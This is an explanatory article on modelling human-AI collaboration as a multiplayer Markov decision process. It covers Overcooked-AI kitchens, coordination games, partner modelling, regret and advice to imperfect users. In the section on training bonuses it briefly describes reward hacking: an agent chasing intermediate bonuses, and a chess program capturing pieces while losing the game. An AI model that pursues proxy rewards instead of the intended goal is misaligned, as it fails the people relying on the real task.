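# Human-AI collaboration as a multiplayer Markov decision process, and how models of the human partner expose failures

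## Background: decision processes, learned policies and the cooking game

In human-AI collaboration, a person and an AI system work on a shared task, and neither controls the result alone. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists healthcare, autonomous driving and assistive robotics among the fields that need it. Researchers commonly describe such a task as a multiplayer Markov decision process, a mathematical model with a set of situations, a set of actions for each player, a rule for what happens next and a score that the players share. The model describes the task completely but doesn't specify what the person will do. It extends an older, simpler model with a single player.

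### Decision processes with one player

In a Markov decision process (MDP), a decision-maker, called the agent, acts over a series of time steps. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action, then receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, uses one function, p(s′, r | s, a), to describe everything about the agent's surroundings. The function gives the probability that state s′ and reward r follow when the agent takes action a in state s.

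"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The chapter treats this as a requirement on how one describes the state, more than on the world. For example, if a soup has been cooking for twelve steps and that affects when it will be done, the state must include those twelve steps as a count.

One example is a cook who works alone with one pot. There are three states: the pot is empty, a soup is ready, or the kitchen is closed, after which nothing more happens. With an empty pot, the cook can sell bread for 5 points and close, or try to make soup, which works four times in five. With a soup ready, the cook can serve it for 20 points and close, or wait.

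| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | cook | ready | 0.8 | 0 |
| empty | cook | empty | 0.2 | 0 |
| empty | sell bread | closed | 1 | 5 |
| ready | serve | closed | 1 | 20 |
| ready | wait | ready | 1 | 0 |

A policy, written π(a | s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always cook, then serve" is one policy for this kitchen; "toss a coin between cooking and bread, and serve any soup" is another. To compare them one needs a single figure for a whole run, and that figure is the return:

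G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the first reward, R₂ the second, and so on. The discount rate γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. If the soup succeeds on the first attempt, the rewards are 0 and 20, and with γ = 0.9 the return is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the first attempt fails and the second succeeds, the 20 points come a step later and the return is 0.81 × 20 = 16.2.

Because chance decides which run occurs, policies are compared by expected return, the average over all possible runs weighted by their probabilities. Nobody has to list the runs. The value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands, a relation known as the Bellman equation. For the policy that always cooks and then serves, a ready soup is worth 20, so

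v(empty) = 0.9 × [0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × v(empty)],

which gives v(empty) = 14.4 / 0.82, or about 17.6. The coin-tossing policy comes to about 10.7 and selling bread at once to 5. Cooking is therefore best, though only for an agent that gives some weight to the future: at γ = 0 the agent would take the bread, and the two choices break even at γ = 5/17, roughly 0.29.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent's goal in nearly the same way, as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, with no discount when the task has a fixed last step. Scores in games of fixed length are usually undiscounted sums of this kind.

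### How an agent comes by its policy

The three-state kitchen is small enough to solve by hand. In most tasks the table is unknown or far too long to write out, so reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The agent acts, collects rewards, and shifts its policy towards the actions that brought higher returns. One of the simplest methods averages the returns that followed each action in each state. These averages approach the true values as the number of visits grows. When there are too many states for separate averages, a neural network estimates the values or outputs the action probabilities directly, and training adjusts it to make actions with better-than-expected returns more likely. The agent must sometimes try actions that do not look best, because it would otherwise have no evidence about them. In states unlike any seen in training, the network has to extrapolate, and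 its output may be poor.

Training an agent for a two-player task requires a second player. In self-play, that player is a copy of the agent, so it improves as the agent does. Self-play has produced programs that beat human experts at Go and other competitive games without ever playing a human in training. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation for this success and doubt that the success carries over to collaboration. When one player's gain is the other's loss, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent does no worse than it expected if the opponent makes a mistake. In their small example, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7. In their second example, the players share a score. The agent aims for the 8 points that two perfect players would get, but its partner makes a mistake and both get 1, the lowest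 possible score.

Another weakness of self-play in shared tasks is that two copies can settle on conventions nobody else knows. Carroll and colleagues cite programs for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. After training together, the programs used the hint "red" or "yellow" to signal that the newest card was playable, which a human partner would have no reason to assume.

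Behaviour cloning trains a policy on recordings of people, without using the score. The policy learns to predict which action the person took in each recorded state, much as an image classifier learns to predict a label. If the recordings contain a hundred moments when a cook holding an onion stood near a half-full pot, and the cook stepped towards the pot in seventy of them, the cloned policy will give that step a probability of about 0.7. Carroll and colleagues represent each state with 64 features, including the relative positions of the other player, the nearest onion and the nearest dish. The policy learns people's detours and hesitations along with their skill, because the procedure does not separate them. A cloned policy can play the game as an agent or stand in for the person while another agent is trained or tested.

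### The rules of Overcooked-AI

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Carroll and colleagues built it to compare agents trained with copies of themselves to agents trained with a model of human play. Two cooks move around a small kitchen on a grid and try to serve as many onion soups as they can within a time limit, which is 400 time steps in the standard test.

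At every time step, each cook takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay put, or "interact" with the square in front of them. Cooks interact with dispensers to take onions or dishes, which are unlimited, and with counters to put an object down or pick one up. A soup needs three onions in a pot and 20 time steps of cooking. One of the cooks must then lift it out with a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup served earns the team 20 points.

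Each soup therefore takes at least nine interactions: three to fetch onions, three to drop them in the pot, and one each to take a dish, fill it and serve it. In a kitchen with one pot, every soup occupies the pot for 20 steps, so 400 steps cannot yield more than 20 soups, or 400 points. Real play must fall short of that because players also need time to fill the pot.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the state of the game consists of the cooks' positions, the directions they face, what they hold, where objects lie, what is in each pot and how long it has cooked. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) describes the game as fully observable, so both players can see all of this, but neither can see what the other intends to do next.

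Agents earn points only for serving soup, which an untrained agent moving at random rarely does. Designers therefore add small bonuses for intermediate steps during training. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* uses 3 points for putting an ingredient in a pot, 3 for picking up a plate and 5 for picking up a finished soup. The risk is that an agent pursues the bonuses instead of the final goal. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces and may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. Carroll and colleagues gradually reduce their bonuses to zero during training, so that only served soups count by the end.

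The rules vary somewhat between versions, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable. According to the project's own page, HumanCompatibleAI's *Overcooked-AI*, a soup can now have up to three ingredients. In CoGrid's *Overcooked*, a later reimplementation, soups cook for 30 steps and players have a seventh action. *OvercookedV2* (2025) adds recipes and can restrict how far each player sees, though it can also reproduce the original game.

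### The five original kitchens

Carroll and colleagues designed five layouts, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still uses them for testing. The layouts differ in what the two cooks have to agree on. In some, the difficulty is mostly keeping out of each other's way, while in others it is dividing up the work. CoGrid's printed maps of the two smallest show how little room the cooks have. C marks a counter, U a pot, O an onion dispenser, = the plates and @ the serving area, and blanks are floor.

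```
Cramped Room      Coordination Ring

CCUCC             CCCUC
O   O             C   U
C   C             = C C
C=C@C             O   C
                  CO@CC
```

In Cramped Room, two cooks share six squares of floor. Only one of those squares touches the pot, so a cook who lingers there keeps the other from filling the pot. The division of labour hardly matters, because either cook can reach everything within a few steps. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) says players can score highly in this layout without much coordination, provided they avoid collisions.

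Coordination Ring has eight floor squares around a central counter, with onions, plates and the serving area towards the bottom left and two pots at the top right. The cooks have to travel back and forth between these corners and cannot pass each other. They can keep moving if both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise, but if they go in opposite directions, they meet head-on and one must turn back. *MARS-RA* (2026) adds that a good score depends on keeping both pots in use, which means more trips through the same corners.

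Asymmetric Advantages puts the cooks in separate areas, so they cannot collide, with two pots in the middle that both can reach. Each cook could make soup alone, but on the left the serving area is close to the pots and the onions are far away, while on the right it is the other way round. The pair does best if the right-hand cook fills the pots and the left-hand cook plates and serves. Each player therefore has to notice where the other has the advantage and leave that work to them.

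Forced Coordination also separates the cooks, and neither can finish a soup without the other. The left side has the onions and plates, and the right side has the pots and the serving area, so the left-hand cook has to pass every onion and plate across the counter. According to *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024), the weaker player limits the score. The layout also makes training harder, because the right-hand agent has nothing to practise with until the left-hand agent passes something over, which seldom happens in random play.

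Counter Circuit, the last of the five, is a larger ring around a long table, with pots, onions, plates and serving area on four different sides. If both cooks carry each onion all the way round, they can serve soups, but slowly, and they get in each other's way in the narrow aisles. It is faster for one cook to set onions on the central table and the other to pick them up on the far side, next to the pots. This works only if both cooks understand the method, because the first cook's effort is wasted if the other never looks for onions on the table.

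### Good averages and rare failures

Testers usually report an agent's score in these kitchens as an average over many games. Suppose an agent earns 200 points with almost everyone but none with one person in 200, perhaps because that person leaves plates on a counter that the agent needs. The average drops from 200 to 199. A trial with 60 people has about a three in four chance of including no such person, but a product with 100,000 users would have about 500 of them.

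*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021), which presents a set of tests for the game, argues that this is normal for systems that work with people. Unusual cases form a long tail that no user study of reasonable size will cover, and people change their behaviour once an agent is in use, so the games played before release are an imperfect sample of those played after it. More games of the same kind would find the rare failures only slowly. An agent can score well on average and still fail with some people, so a tester has to decide where to look for those failures.

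## The multiplayer Markov decision process, part by part

A tester who has to decide where to look for failures needs a list of everything that can vary in a shared task. Knott and colleagues get theirs from the task's formal definition. They define an n-player Markov decision process, or multiplayer MDP, as a tuple (an ordered list of parts):

M = ⟨S, {A⁽ⁱ⁾}, T, P, γ, R⟩

| Part | Meaning | For a person and an AI in Overcooked-AI |
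|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states | every arrangement of cooks, objects and pots |
| A⁽ⁱ⁾ | the actions open to player i | the same six for each cook |
| T | the transition function: the probability of each next state, for a given state and one action per player | a cook steps onto a free square; a full pot cooks for one more step |
| P | the probabilities of the possible first states | usually one fixed state with empty pots |
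| γ | the discount rate | 1 if only the total score counts |
| R | the reward, one number that all players share | 20 points for a soup, whoever serves it |

The main change from the one-player model is that T and R depend on every player's action. Two cooks with six actions each have 36 possible joint actions, but each cook chooses only their own action, without seeing the other's choice.

The tuple does not specify which players are human, and players can take quite different kinds of actions. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) describes AI-assisted programming in which the person writes prompts, checks outputs and edits code, while the AI writes code or flags uncertainty before continuing.

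A game starts in a state drawn from P. At each step every player's policy supplies an action, R gives the reward and T gives the next state. The players' common aim is to make the expected return as high as possible:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ⁽¹⁾, …, aₜ⁽ⁿ⁾) ]

### Two players and two objects

A task with a single step is enough to show why this aim can be hard to reach. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, describe a person and an AI who have to put out a fire. They need both a fire extinguisher and a hydrant, each of them can fetch one, and they cannot talk. Without the map and the walking distances, the task looks like this:

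- **States:** "start" and "finished". Every game begins in "start".
- **Actions:** each player takes the extinguisher or the hydrant.
- **Transitions:** all four joint actions lead from "start" to "finished" with probability 1.
- **Reward:** 1 if the players take different objects, 0 if they take the same one. The discount rate has no effect, because there is only one reward.

| | AI takes extinguisher | AI takes hydrant |
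|---|---|---|
| Person takes extinguisher | 0 | 1 |
| Person takes hydrant | 1 | 0 |

If the person takes the extinguisher with probability p and the AI takes it with probability q, the expected reward is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. Two players who each toss a coin get 0.5 on average, while a single controller who moved both players would get 1 every time.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that matches the models of game theory to those of reinforcement learning, explains that if the players share a reward and all see the state, the best value they can reach together equals the best value a single controller could reach by choosing their joint actions. But this result gives separate players no way to agree on a joint action when several are equally good. In the fire example, two joint actions are perfect. If the person has one in mind and the AI has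 the other, both take the same object and score 0. The AI's better choice depends on p, which the tuple doesn't specify.

Researchers more often study the opposite task, in which both players must choose the same thing. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) use a lever game to show that the two tasks differ only in how the actions are labeled. Swapping the labels on the second player's two levers turns a reward for matching into a reward for differing.

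Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, use a matching game to separate choices determined by the rules from those left to the players. Two players each pull one of four arms and score a point if they both pull the same winning arm. The rules determine the choice when there is only one winning arm, but when there are two, the partners have to settle on one through repeated play. The result is a convention, and the fire task depends entirely on conventions of this kind.

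The difference between matching and differing matters, though, when the players are two copies of one program. If the program always makes the same choice and can't tell which player it is, its copies will always match and never differ. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) describe two Waymo self-driving cars that met at a narrow passage and each kept trying to give way to the other. Giving way works well with human drivers because they go ahead.

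### Why the past matters when states are Markov

In Knott and colleagues' definition, a player's policy π⁽ⁱ⁾(a | h, s) may depend on the present state s and on the history h of all earlier states and actions. The history can be useful because the partner's earlier actions are evidence about which action the partner will take next. The Markov property doesn't cover that choice. It means only that, once the players' actions are given, the present state contains everything else that bears on what happens next.

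Suppose the two players face the fire twice, and see each other's first choice before making the second. The second round has the same actions and rewards as the first, whatever the players chose, so the state does not need to record their choices. Players who ignore the past toss coins twice and expect 1 point in total. Players who repeat their choices after a success, and toss again after a failure, expect 1.25 points in total, with 0.5 from the first round and 0.75 from the second.

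Treutlein and colleagues analyse the lever version of this game and point out that switching after a success works just as well as repeating, as long as both players do it. If one repeats and the other switches, a failure follows every success. The expected total is then 0.75 points, less than the coin-tossers get.

In longer games, the agent has more of its partner's behavior to learn from. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) models Overcooked-AI as a two-player MDP in which the agent sees the whole state. The partner keeps one policy for the whole game, but the agent cannot see that policy or work it out from a single time step, so it uses longer stretches of play to choose among skills it has learned. Knott and colleagues make the same point formally by treating the partner's policy as a hidden part of the state. The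 agent then faces a partially observable MDP, a one-player model in which the player sees only part of the state.

### Shared and opposed rewards

In a shared task, a partner's mistake hurts the AI, whereas an opponent's mistake helps it. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small game trees in which the AI moves first and the person replies. The AI got 7 points instead of 3 when an opponent made a mistake, and 1 instead of 8 when a collaborator did.

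The direction of the effect does not depend on these numbers. Let u(a, b) be the AI's points when it plays a and the person replies with b. In the two games the AI plans for

- competitive: max over a of [ min over b of u(a, b) ]
- collaborative: max over a of [ max over b of u(a, b) ]

A competitive agent assumes the worst reply to its move, so any other reply gives it at least the reward it expected, while a collaborative agent assumes the best reply, so any other reply gives it at most the reward it expected. The trees are constructed examples, so they don't measure how much people's mistakes reduce reward in practice.

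Partners who make no mistakes can fail as well. Treutlein and colleagues note that in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, all optimal policies are interchangeable against an optimal opponent. Optimal policies for a shared reward often aren't interchangeable. In Treutlein and colleagues' example, robots each learn with their own training partner to avoid collisions by swerving left or right. When robots from separate training runs meet, they crash half the time.

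An agent could protect itself by choosing actions that do reasonably well whatever the partner does, but this caution has a price. Garrido-Merchán gives a game in which both players receive the number in the table:

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| Agent plays B | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| Agent plays C | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Early in training, the partner tries all three actions equally often. The agent then averages −3.3 points with A, −4.7 with B and 1.3 with C, so it learns to play C. A partner that learns the same way also learns to play C, and the pair ends up scoring 4 points when 10 were available.

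### Variants of the model

Several related models keep most of the tuple and change one part of it.

**Private observations.** In a decentralised partially observable MDP (Dec-POMDP), each player receives its own observation instead of the full state. Zhang and colleagues model human-AI collaboration this way, as does tau2-bench, a test of language agents in telephone support. A game in which every player observes the full state is a special case of a Dec-POMDP.

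Hayler and colleagues use a small Dec-POMDP called Cat & Dog to test language models. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, which a wall hides from Bob. She can end the game for 1 point, lose 5 points to remove the wall, or turn a light on Bob's side on or off without losing points. Bob can then end the game for half a point or guess the animal, which scores 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. If both players take "on" to mean "cat", they get 10 points, and the opposite code works equally well. Players who haven't agreed on a code do best if Alice removes the wall, which guarantees them a net 5 points because Bob can see the animal before he guesses.

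Pairs of different language models scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat" and GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog", and each model's written reasoning treated its own interpretation as the natural one. Hayler and colleagues think the likely causes are weak reasoning about the partner and a failure to notice that no shared code exists, but their game cannot distinguish between the two.

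Private observations also make planning much harder. To predict its partner, an agent must consider what the partner has seen as well as the state. According to Garrido-Merchán's survey of complexity results, planning with a shared reward and a fully visible state takes time polynomial in the number of states and joint actions, but planning in a finite Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, which rules out any polynomial-time method.

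Sometimes the players should even ignore what they see. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two rescuers each get a signal about which of two doors hides a victim, and each signal is right 80% of the time. They score 10 if both enter the right door and −10 if both enter the wrong one. If they lose 2 points for splitting up, they should follow their signals, for an expected score of 5.36. If they lose 20, following the signals gives an expected score of −0.4, and they do better to agree beforehand on one door and ignore the signals, for an expected score of 0.

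The hidden information can also concern the reward. In *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024), two players try to pull the same lever out of three, but each sees the levers' values with different random errors. The game is a simplified version of product designers choosing one feature to build when they have different estimates of each feature's worth. *Multi-View Decision Processes*, by Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, describes cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which only the person understands the task at first. The person demonstrates the task and should choose demonstrations with the AI's likely response in mind.

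**Separate rewards.** In a general-sum game, each player has its own reward function. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) models a person and an AI this way, with rewards R₁ and R₂. Zero-sum games are the special case R₂ = −R₁. Suppose the hydrant is heavy, and whoever carries it loses 0.4 points. Both players still want the fire out, but each would rather take the extinguisher. There may be no pair of policies that is best for both, so analysts look for equilibria, pairs in which neither player gains by changing policy alone. A best pair under a shared reward is always an equilibrium, but an equilibrium can score far below the best pair, as the one worth 4 points does in the game above.

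**Turns.** In many tasks, players take turns. Shih and colleagues fit these tasks into the two-player model by adding whose turn it is to the state and ignoring the action of the player whose turn it isn't. The fire example becomes trivial with turns, because the second player sees which object is gone and takes the other. Cat & Dog also has turns but remains hard, because Bob sees Alice's signal but not the animal.

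In a modified-action MDP, one player can change what the other ends up doing. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025) uses this model for conversations in which one language model makes suggestions and another, the collaborator, decides what to do with them. The state is the conversation so far.

In their example, the players must test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The cards show U, S, 8 and 9, and the right answer is to turn over U and 9. The collaborator plans to turn over only U. Its partner suggests also turning over 8, which cannot test the rule, and a collaborator that accepts every suggestion turns over U and 8. Nath and Krishnaswamy prove that a policy trained as though nobody could influence its actions is generally not the best one in this model. They prefer this model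 to an ordinary two-player one because it lets them hold the suggesting player's policy fixed, which they consider more natural for language models. An ordinary two-player model also allows a fixed partner, so the choice between the two is largely a matter of convenience.

**Different beliefs about the transitions.** Dimitrakakis and colleagues study players who want the same thing but disagree about what their actions will cause. In their example, the driver of a self-driving car gives too much weight to rare events and sometimes takes over when the car would have done better. In their model, the AI has the correct transition probabilities and commits to a policy. The person then chooses the policy that looks best under their own, possibly mistaken, probabilities.

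They also limit how much the AI can lose by wrongly assuming that the person shares its beliefs. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 2γd/(1 − γ)², where d is the largest total difference between the two sets of probabilities for any one step. This limit is loose. At γ = 0.9 it equals 180d, but no policy can earn more than 10 in total, so the limit is uninformative once d exceeds about 0.056, which happens if the AI and the person disagree by three percentage points about the probability of a single outcome.

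### Objections to the assumptions

Critics can question the model's assumptions that the reward is shared, the states are known and the players are fixed. A defender can often answer by representing the difficulty in the person's policy rather than in the tuple.

People rarely want exactly what the score measures. A cook may enjoy serving soup and neglect the onions, or may dislike walking far. R can still be defended as a description of the task, with such preferences showing up in how the person plays. A result in Garrido-Merchán's monograph supports this defense. Once the partner's policy is fixed, the agent faces a one-player problem that depends on what the partner does, not why.

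That answer is enough to predict a score, but it does not show that the score is the right one. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* argues that correct, maintainable code and proper human oversight matter in AI-assisted programming, as well as whether the user accepts the AI's code. Designers can write those aims into R if the user shares them. If the user would rather skip the checks and finish early, a single reward has to favour either the designers' aims or the user's, and a general-sum model fits better.

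Another objection concerns the assumption that states are known. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* treats people's behaviour as depending partly on an unobserved internal state that changes over time. Tiredness and trust would be examples, and neither appears in a description of a kitchen. However, for any partner with a hidden internal state, there is a history-dependent policy that averages over the unseen causes and produces the same games with the same probabilities. For example, if a cook who has ignored two finished soups is probably tired, the policy can assign a high probability to that cook ignoring a third.

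The objection therefore applies only to models in which the person's policy depends on the present state alone. A policy that depends on the full history is hard to estimate, however. With 36 joint actions per step, two cooks can produce about 3.7 quadrillion different sequences of actions in ten steps. Nobody can estimate a separate probability for each, so every workable model summarises the history and may leave out information needed to predict what the person does next.

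The last assumption is that the players stay the same. The tuple fixes only who plays, but many methods also assume that the partner doesn't adapt to the agent. In the full version of the fire example, this second assumption can delay putting out the fire. The hydrant is closer to the person. An AI that expects the person to fetch it no matter what the AI does goes for the distant extinguisher, and the fire is out after 12 steps. If the person watches the AI and adapts, the AI can head for the hydrant and leave the extinguisher to the person, which takes 9 steps.

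A history-dependent policy can describe a person who reacts in this way. It can also describe people who change from one game to the next, if we treat the whole series as one long game. But the guarantees that hold for a partner with a fixed policy still don't apply.

In *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes*, Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues (2019) study what an agent can achieve when its partner changes between games, like a driver getting used to an autopilot. They measure the agent's shortfall against the best single policy it could have chosen in hindsight. Over T games, the average shortfall shrinks towards zero if the partner's change from one game to the next is at most of order T^(−α), for some α above 0. With α = 1, ten times as many games reduce the guaranteed limit on the average shortfall to about 37% of its former size. If the changes need not become smaller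 (α = 0), no efficient method is guaranteed to make the average shortfall vanish, assuming that a standard problem in learning theory is as hard as researchers believe. The positive result also requires the agent to know the whole task in advance and see the partner's complete policy after every game, whereas with a real driver it would see only the actions the driver took.

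## The human's policy as the second input

The tuple for the fire task does not specify p, the probability that the person takes the extinguisher. Knott and colleagues point out that human-AI collaboration generally has this gap, because the agent's best policy depends heavily on a human policy it cannot control. Once a designer supplies the human's policy as a second input, the two-player problem becomes a one-player problem that standard methods can solve.

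### From two players to one

Let π⁽ᴴ⁾(b | s) be the probability that the person takes action b in state s. Suppose the designer knows these probabilities and they stay fixed. The agent picks its own action, a, without seeing b, but it can average over everything the person might do:

T′(s′ | s, a) = sum over b of [ π⁽ᴴ⁾(b | s) × T(s′ | s, a, b) ]

R′(s, a) = sum over b of [ π⁽ᴴ⁾(b | s) × R(s, a, b) ]

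The new transition function T′ and reward R′ depend only on the state and the agent's action. Together with the original state space, initial states and discount factor, they form an ordinary MDP in which the person is part of the agent's environment.

Suppose two cooks, a person and an AI agent, stand on either side of a free square, and neither moves if both try to step into it. If the person tries with probability 0.3, the agent's step succeeds with probability 0.7. To the agent, this is the same as a slippery floor on which three steps in ten fail.

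A finite MDP with discounted rewards always has an optimal policy that picks one action in each state. If the partner's policy is known and depends only on the current state, the agent therefore doesn't need to randomize or remember earlier play. If the person's choices also depend on earlier play, the same sum works once the state includes the relevant history.

In practice, designers rarely write out the sums. They put a partner model into the game, let it choose an action at every step, and train the agent by reinforcement learning as if the agent were alone. Knott and colleagues expect the agent to play well with the real person if the model is close enough to that person's policy, so the agent's performance depends heavily on the model's errors.

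### Partners of unknown type

Usually the agent knows at most what kinds of partner it might meet. Let z be the partner's type, which chance decides before the game and the agent never sees. The agent's problem now has the state (s, z), half of it hidden. After each action b by the partner, the agent can update its belief about z with Bayes' rule:

P(z | past, b) ∝ P(z | past) × π⁽ᶻ⁾(b | s)

Suppose a pair faces the fire several times and each player sees the other's choice after every round. Half of all partners take the extinguisher with probability 0.9 each time, and the other half take it with probability 0.1. In the first round the agent can't tell which type of partner it has, so it succeeds half the time. If the partner takes the extinguisher, the agent's belief that its partner is the first type rises from 0.5 to 0.9. In the second round the agent takes the hydrant and succeeds with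 probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The probability does not improve in the third round, because a second observation either confirms the choice the agent would have made anyway or cancels out the first. In the fourth round it rises to about 0.88, close to the 0.9 that the agent would get from the start if it knew the type. An agent without memory stays at 0.5.

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, tested whether agents learn to make such inferences without being told to. In their version of Overcooked-AI, the agent has an extra action that assigns its partner to preparing ingredients or to serving. Partners differ in how fast they do each job. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, outscored a network without memory when both met new partners. It also outscored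 a recurrent network that had trained with only one partner. When the researchers swapped in a partner with the opposite strengths halfway through a game, the agent reassigned the work and soup production recovered.

In another test, the agents could see only their own square, direction and held object. The recurrent agent trained with varied partners averaged 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for a recurrent agent trained with a single partner and 1.08 for the memoryless agent. The memoryless agent's score is weak evidence about partners, since an agent that sees so little also needs memory to track its own work. The difference between 9.43 and 5.8 is stronger evidence, because those two agents both had memory and differed only in their training partners.

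Some evidence suggests that agents can make similar inferences about people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* describes a simple classifier that uses an agent's internal state to estimate whether its partner is at an early, middle or late stage of training. When the researchers applied it to games with people, the players it placed in the late stage reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though the relationship was weak.

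### Best response, cross-play and regret

Let J(π, ρ) be the expected return when the agent follows policy π and its partner follows ρ. Four terms then have exact definitions:

- **Best response:** BR(ρ) is a policy π that makes J(π, ρ) as high as possible for the given partner.
- **Self-play score:** J(π, π), what the agent earns with a copy of itself.
- **Cross-play score:** J(π, ρ), where ρ is a partner that the agent did not train with.
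- **Regret:** J(BR(ρ), ρ) − J(π, ρ), what the best response earns with this partner minus what the agent earns.

The definition of regret comes from *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training agents to work with unfamiliar teammates. *ROTATE* uses "self-play" to mean a partner playing with its own best response, but other papers may use the term differently. When the two seats in a game differ, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) averages the cross-play score over both seat assignments.

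In the fire task, suppose the person takes the extinguisher with probability 0.9.

| Agent's policy | Probability of success | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| take the extinguisher | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| take the hydrant | 0.9 | 0 |
| toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Taking the hydrant is the best response, but it still fails one time in ten because the person sometimes takes the hydrant too. Those failures lower the score but don't add to the regret, since no policy could have prevented them. A low score can come from a weak partner or a weak agent, while regret measures only the shortfall due to the agent.

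The same agent would do badly with a person who prefers the hydrant. If the agent takes the extinguisher with probability q, its regret is 0.8q with a partner at p = 0.9 and 0.8(1 − q) with a partner at p = 0.1. These add up to 0.8, so reducing one increases the other. Wang and colleagues give the extreme case, in which one partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second. The regrets are then q and 1 − q, so every policy has positive regret with at least one partner.

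The agent's best policy depends on whether its designer cares about the average or the worst case. If seven partners in ten always take the extinguisher and the rest always take the hydrant, an agent that always takes the hydrant succeeds 70% of the time, but it always fails with the other three partners. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin succeeds half the time with every partner. Wang and colleagues note that maximising average return is equivalent to minimising average regret, because the best response's score does not depend on the agent. They train for the worst case instead, because nobody knows in advance which partners the agent will meet.

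Memory reduces the conflict when the pair plays more than once. With either of these completely consistent partners, an agent that tosses a coin in the first round and then takes whatever the partner leaves can expect 9.5 successes in ten rounds, for a total regret of 0.5. An agent that makes only one choice cannot adapt this way, however well it has trained.

### When the optimal policy is bad advice

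Some AI systems don't act at all. They suggest actions, and the person decides whether to follow them. It seems natural for such a system to work out the best policy for the task and recommend it, but Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, show with a small example that this can leave the person worse off than no advice. The person chooses left or right at the start, and going right leads to a second choice:

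```
start --- left ----> +0.5
      \
       -- right ---> second choice --- left ----> -1
                                   \
                                    -- right ---> +1
```

The optimal policy is to go right twice, which earns 1. An inexperienced user goes left at the start and earns 0.5. If this user reached the second choice, they would pick either option with equal probability.

Now an assistant suggests going right both times. The user accepts each suggestion with probability α and otherwise does what they would have done alone. At the second choice, the user goes right with probability α + (1 − α)/2, so reaching that point is worth α on average. The user gets there with probability α and otherwise earns 0.5. The expected return is therefore

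(1 − α)/2 + α².

| Probability of accepting (α) | No advice | Always suggest right | Best advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Advice to go right helps only if the user accepts suggestions more than half the time. If they accept less often, the first suggestion tends to lead them to a place where they need the second, which they often ignore. An assistant that accounts for this should suggest going left at the start.

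The better advice comes from the same reduction as before. The assistant's suggestion plays the part of its action, and the transition function becomes a mixture:

T′(s′ | s, a) = α T(s′ | s, a) + (1 − α) × sum over b of [ π⁽ᴴ⁾(b | s) × T(s′ | s, b) ]

An optimal policy for this new MDP never does worse than the user alone, since the assistant could always recommend what the user would have done. This guarantee requires knowing both α and the user's own policy. Dieckow and Murena tested assistants only with simulated users. When they gave an assistant wrong values in a navigation task, its performance suffered most if it greatly overestimated how often the user would accept. They also built an assistant that estimates α and the user's policy from the user's actions. When α was at most 0.3, it did as well in one environment designed to be difficult as an assistant that knew the true values.

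The problem can be much more severe than in the small example. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) prove that for any acceptance probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a task in which the usual optimal advice does worse than no advice by an arbitrarily large margin. Their example also has a state that the person would normally avoid and handle badly, which in medicine might be a new treatment. With a discount rate of 0.5, the advice beats the doctor's current practice only if the doctor follows it more than 95% of the time.

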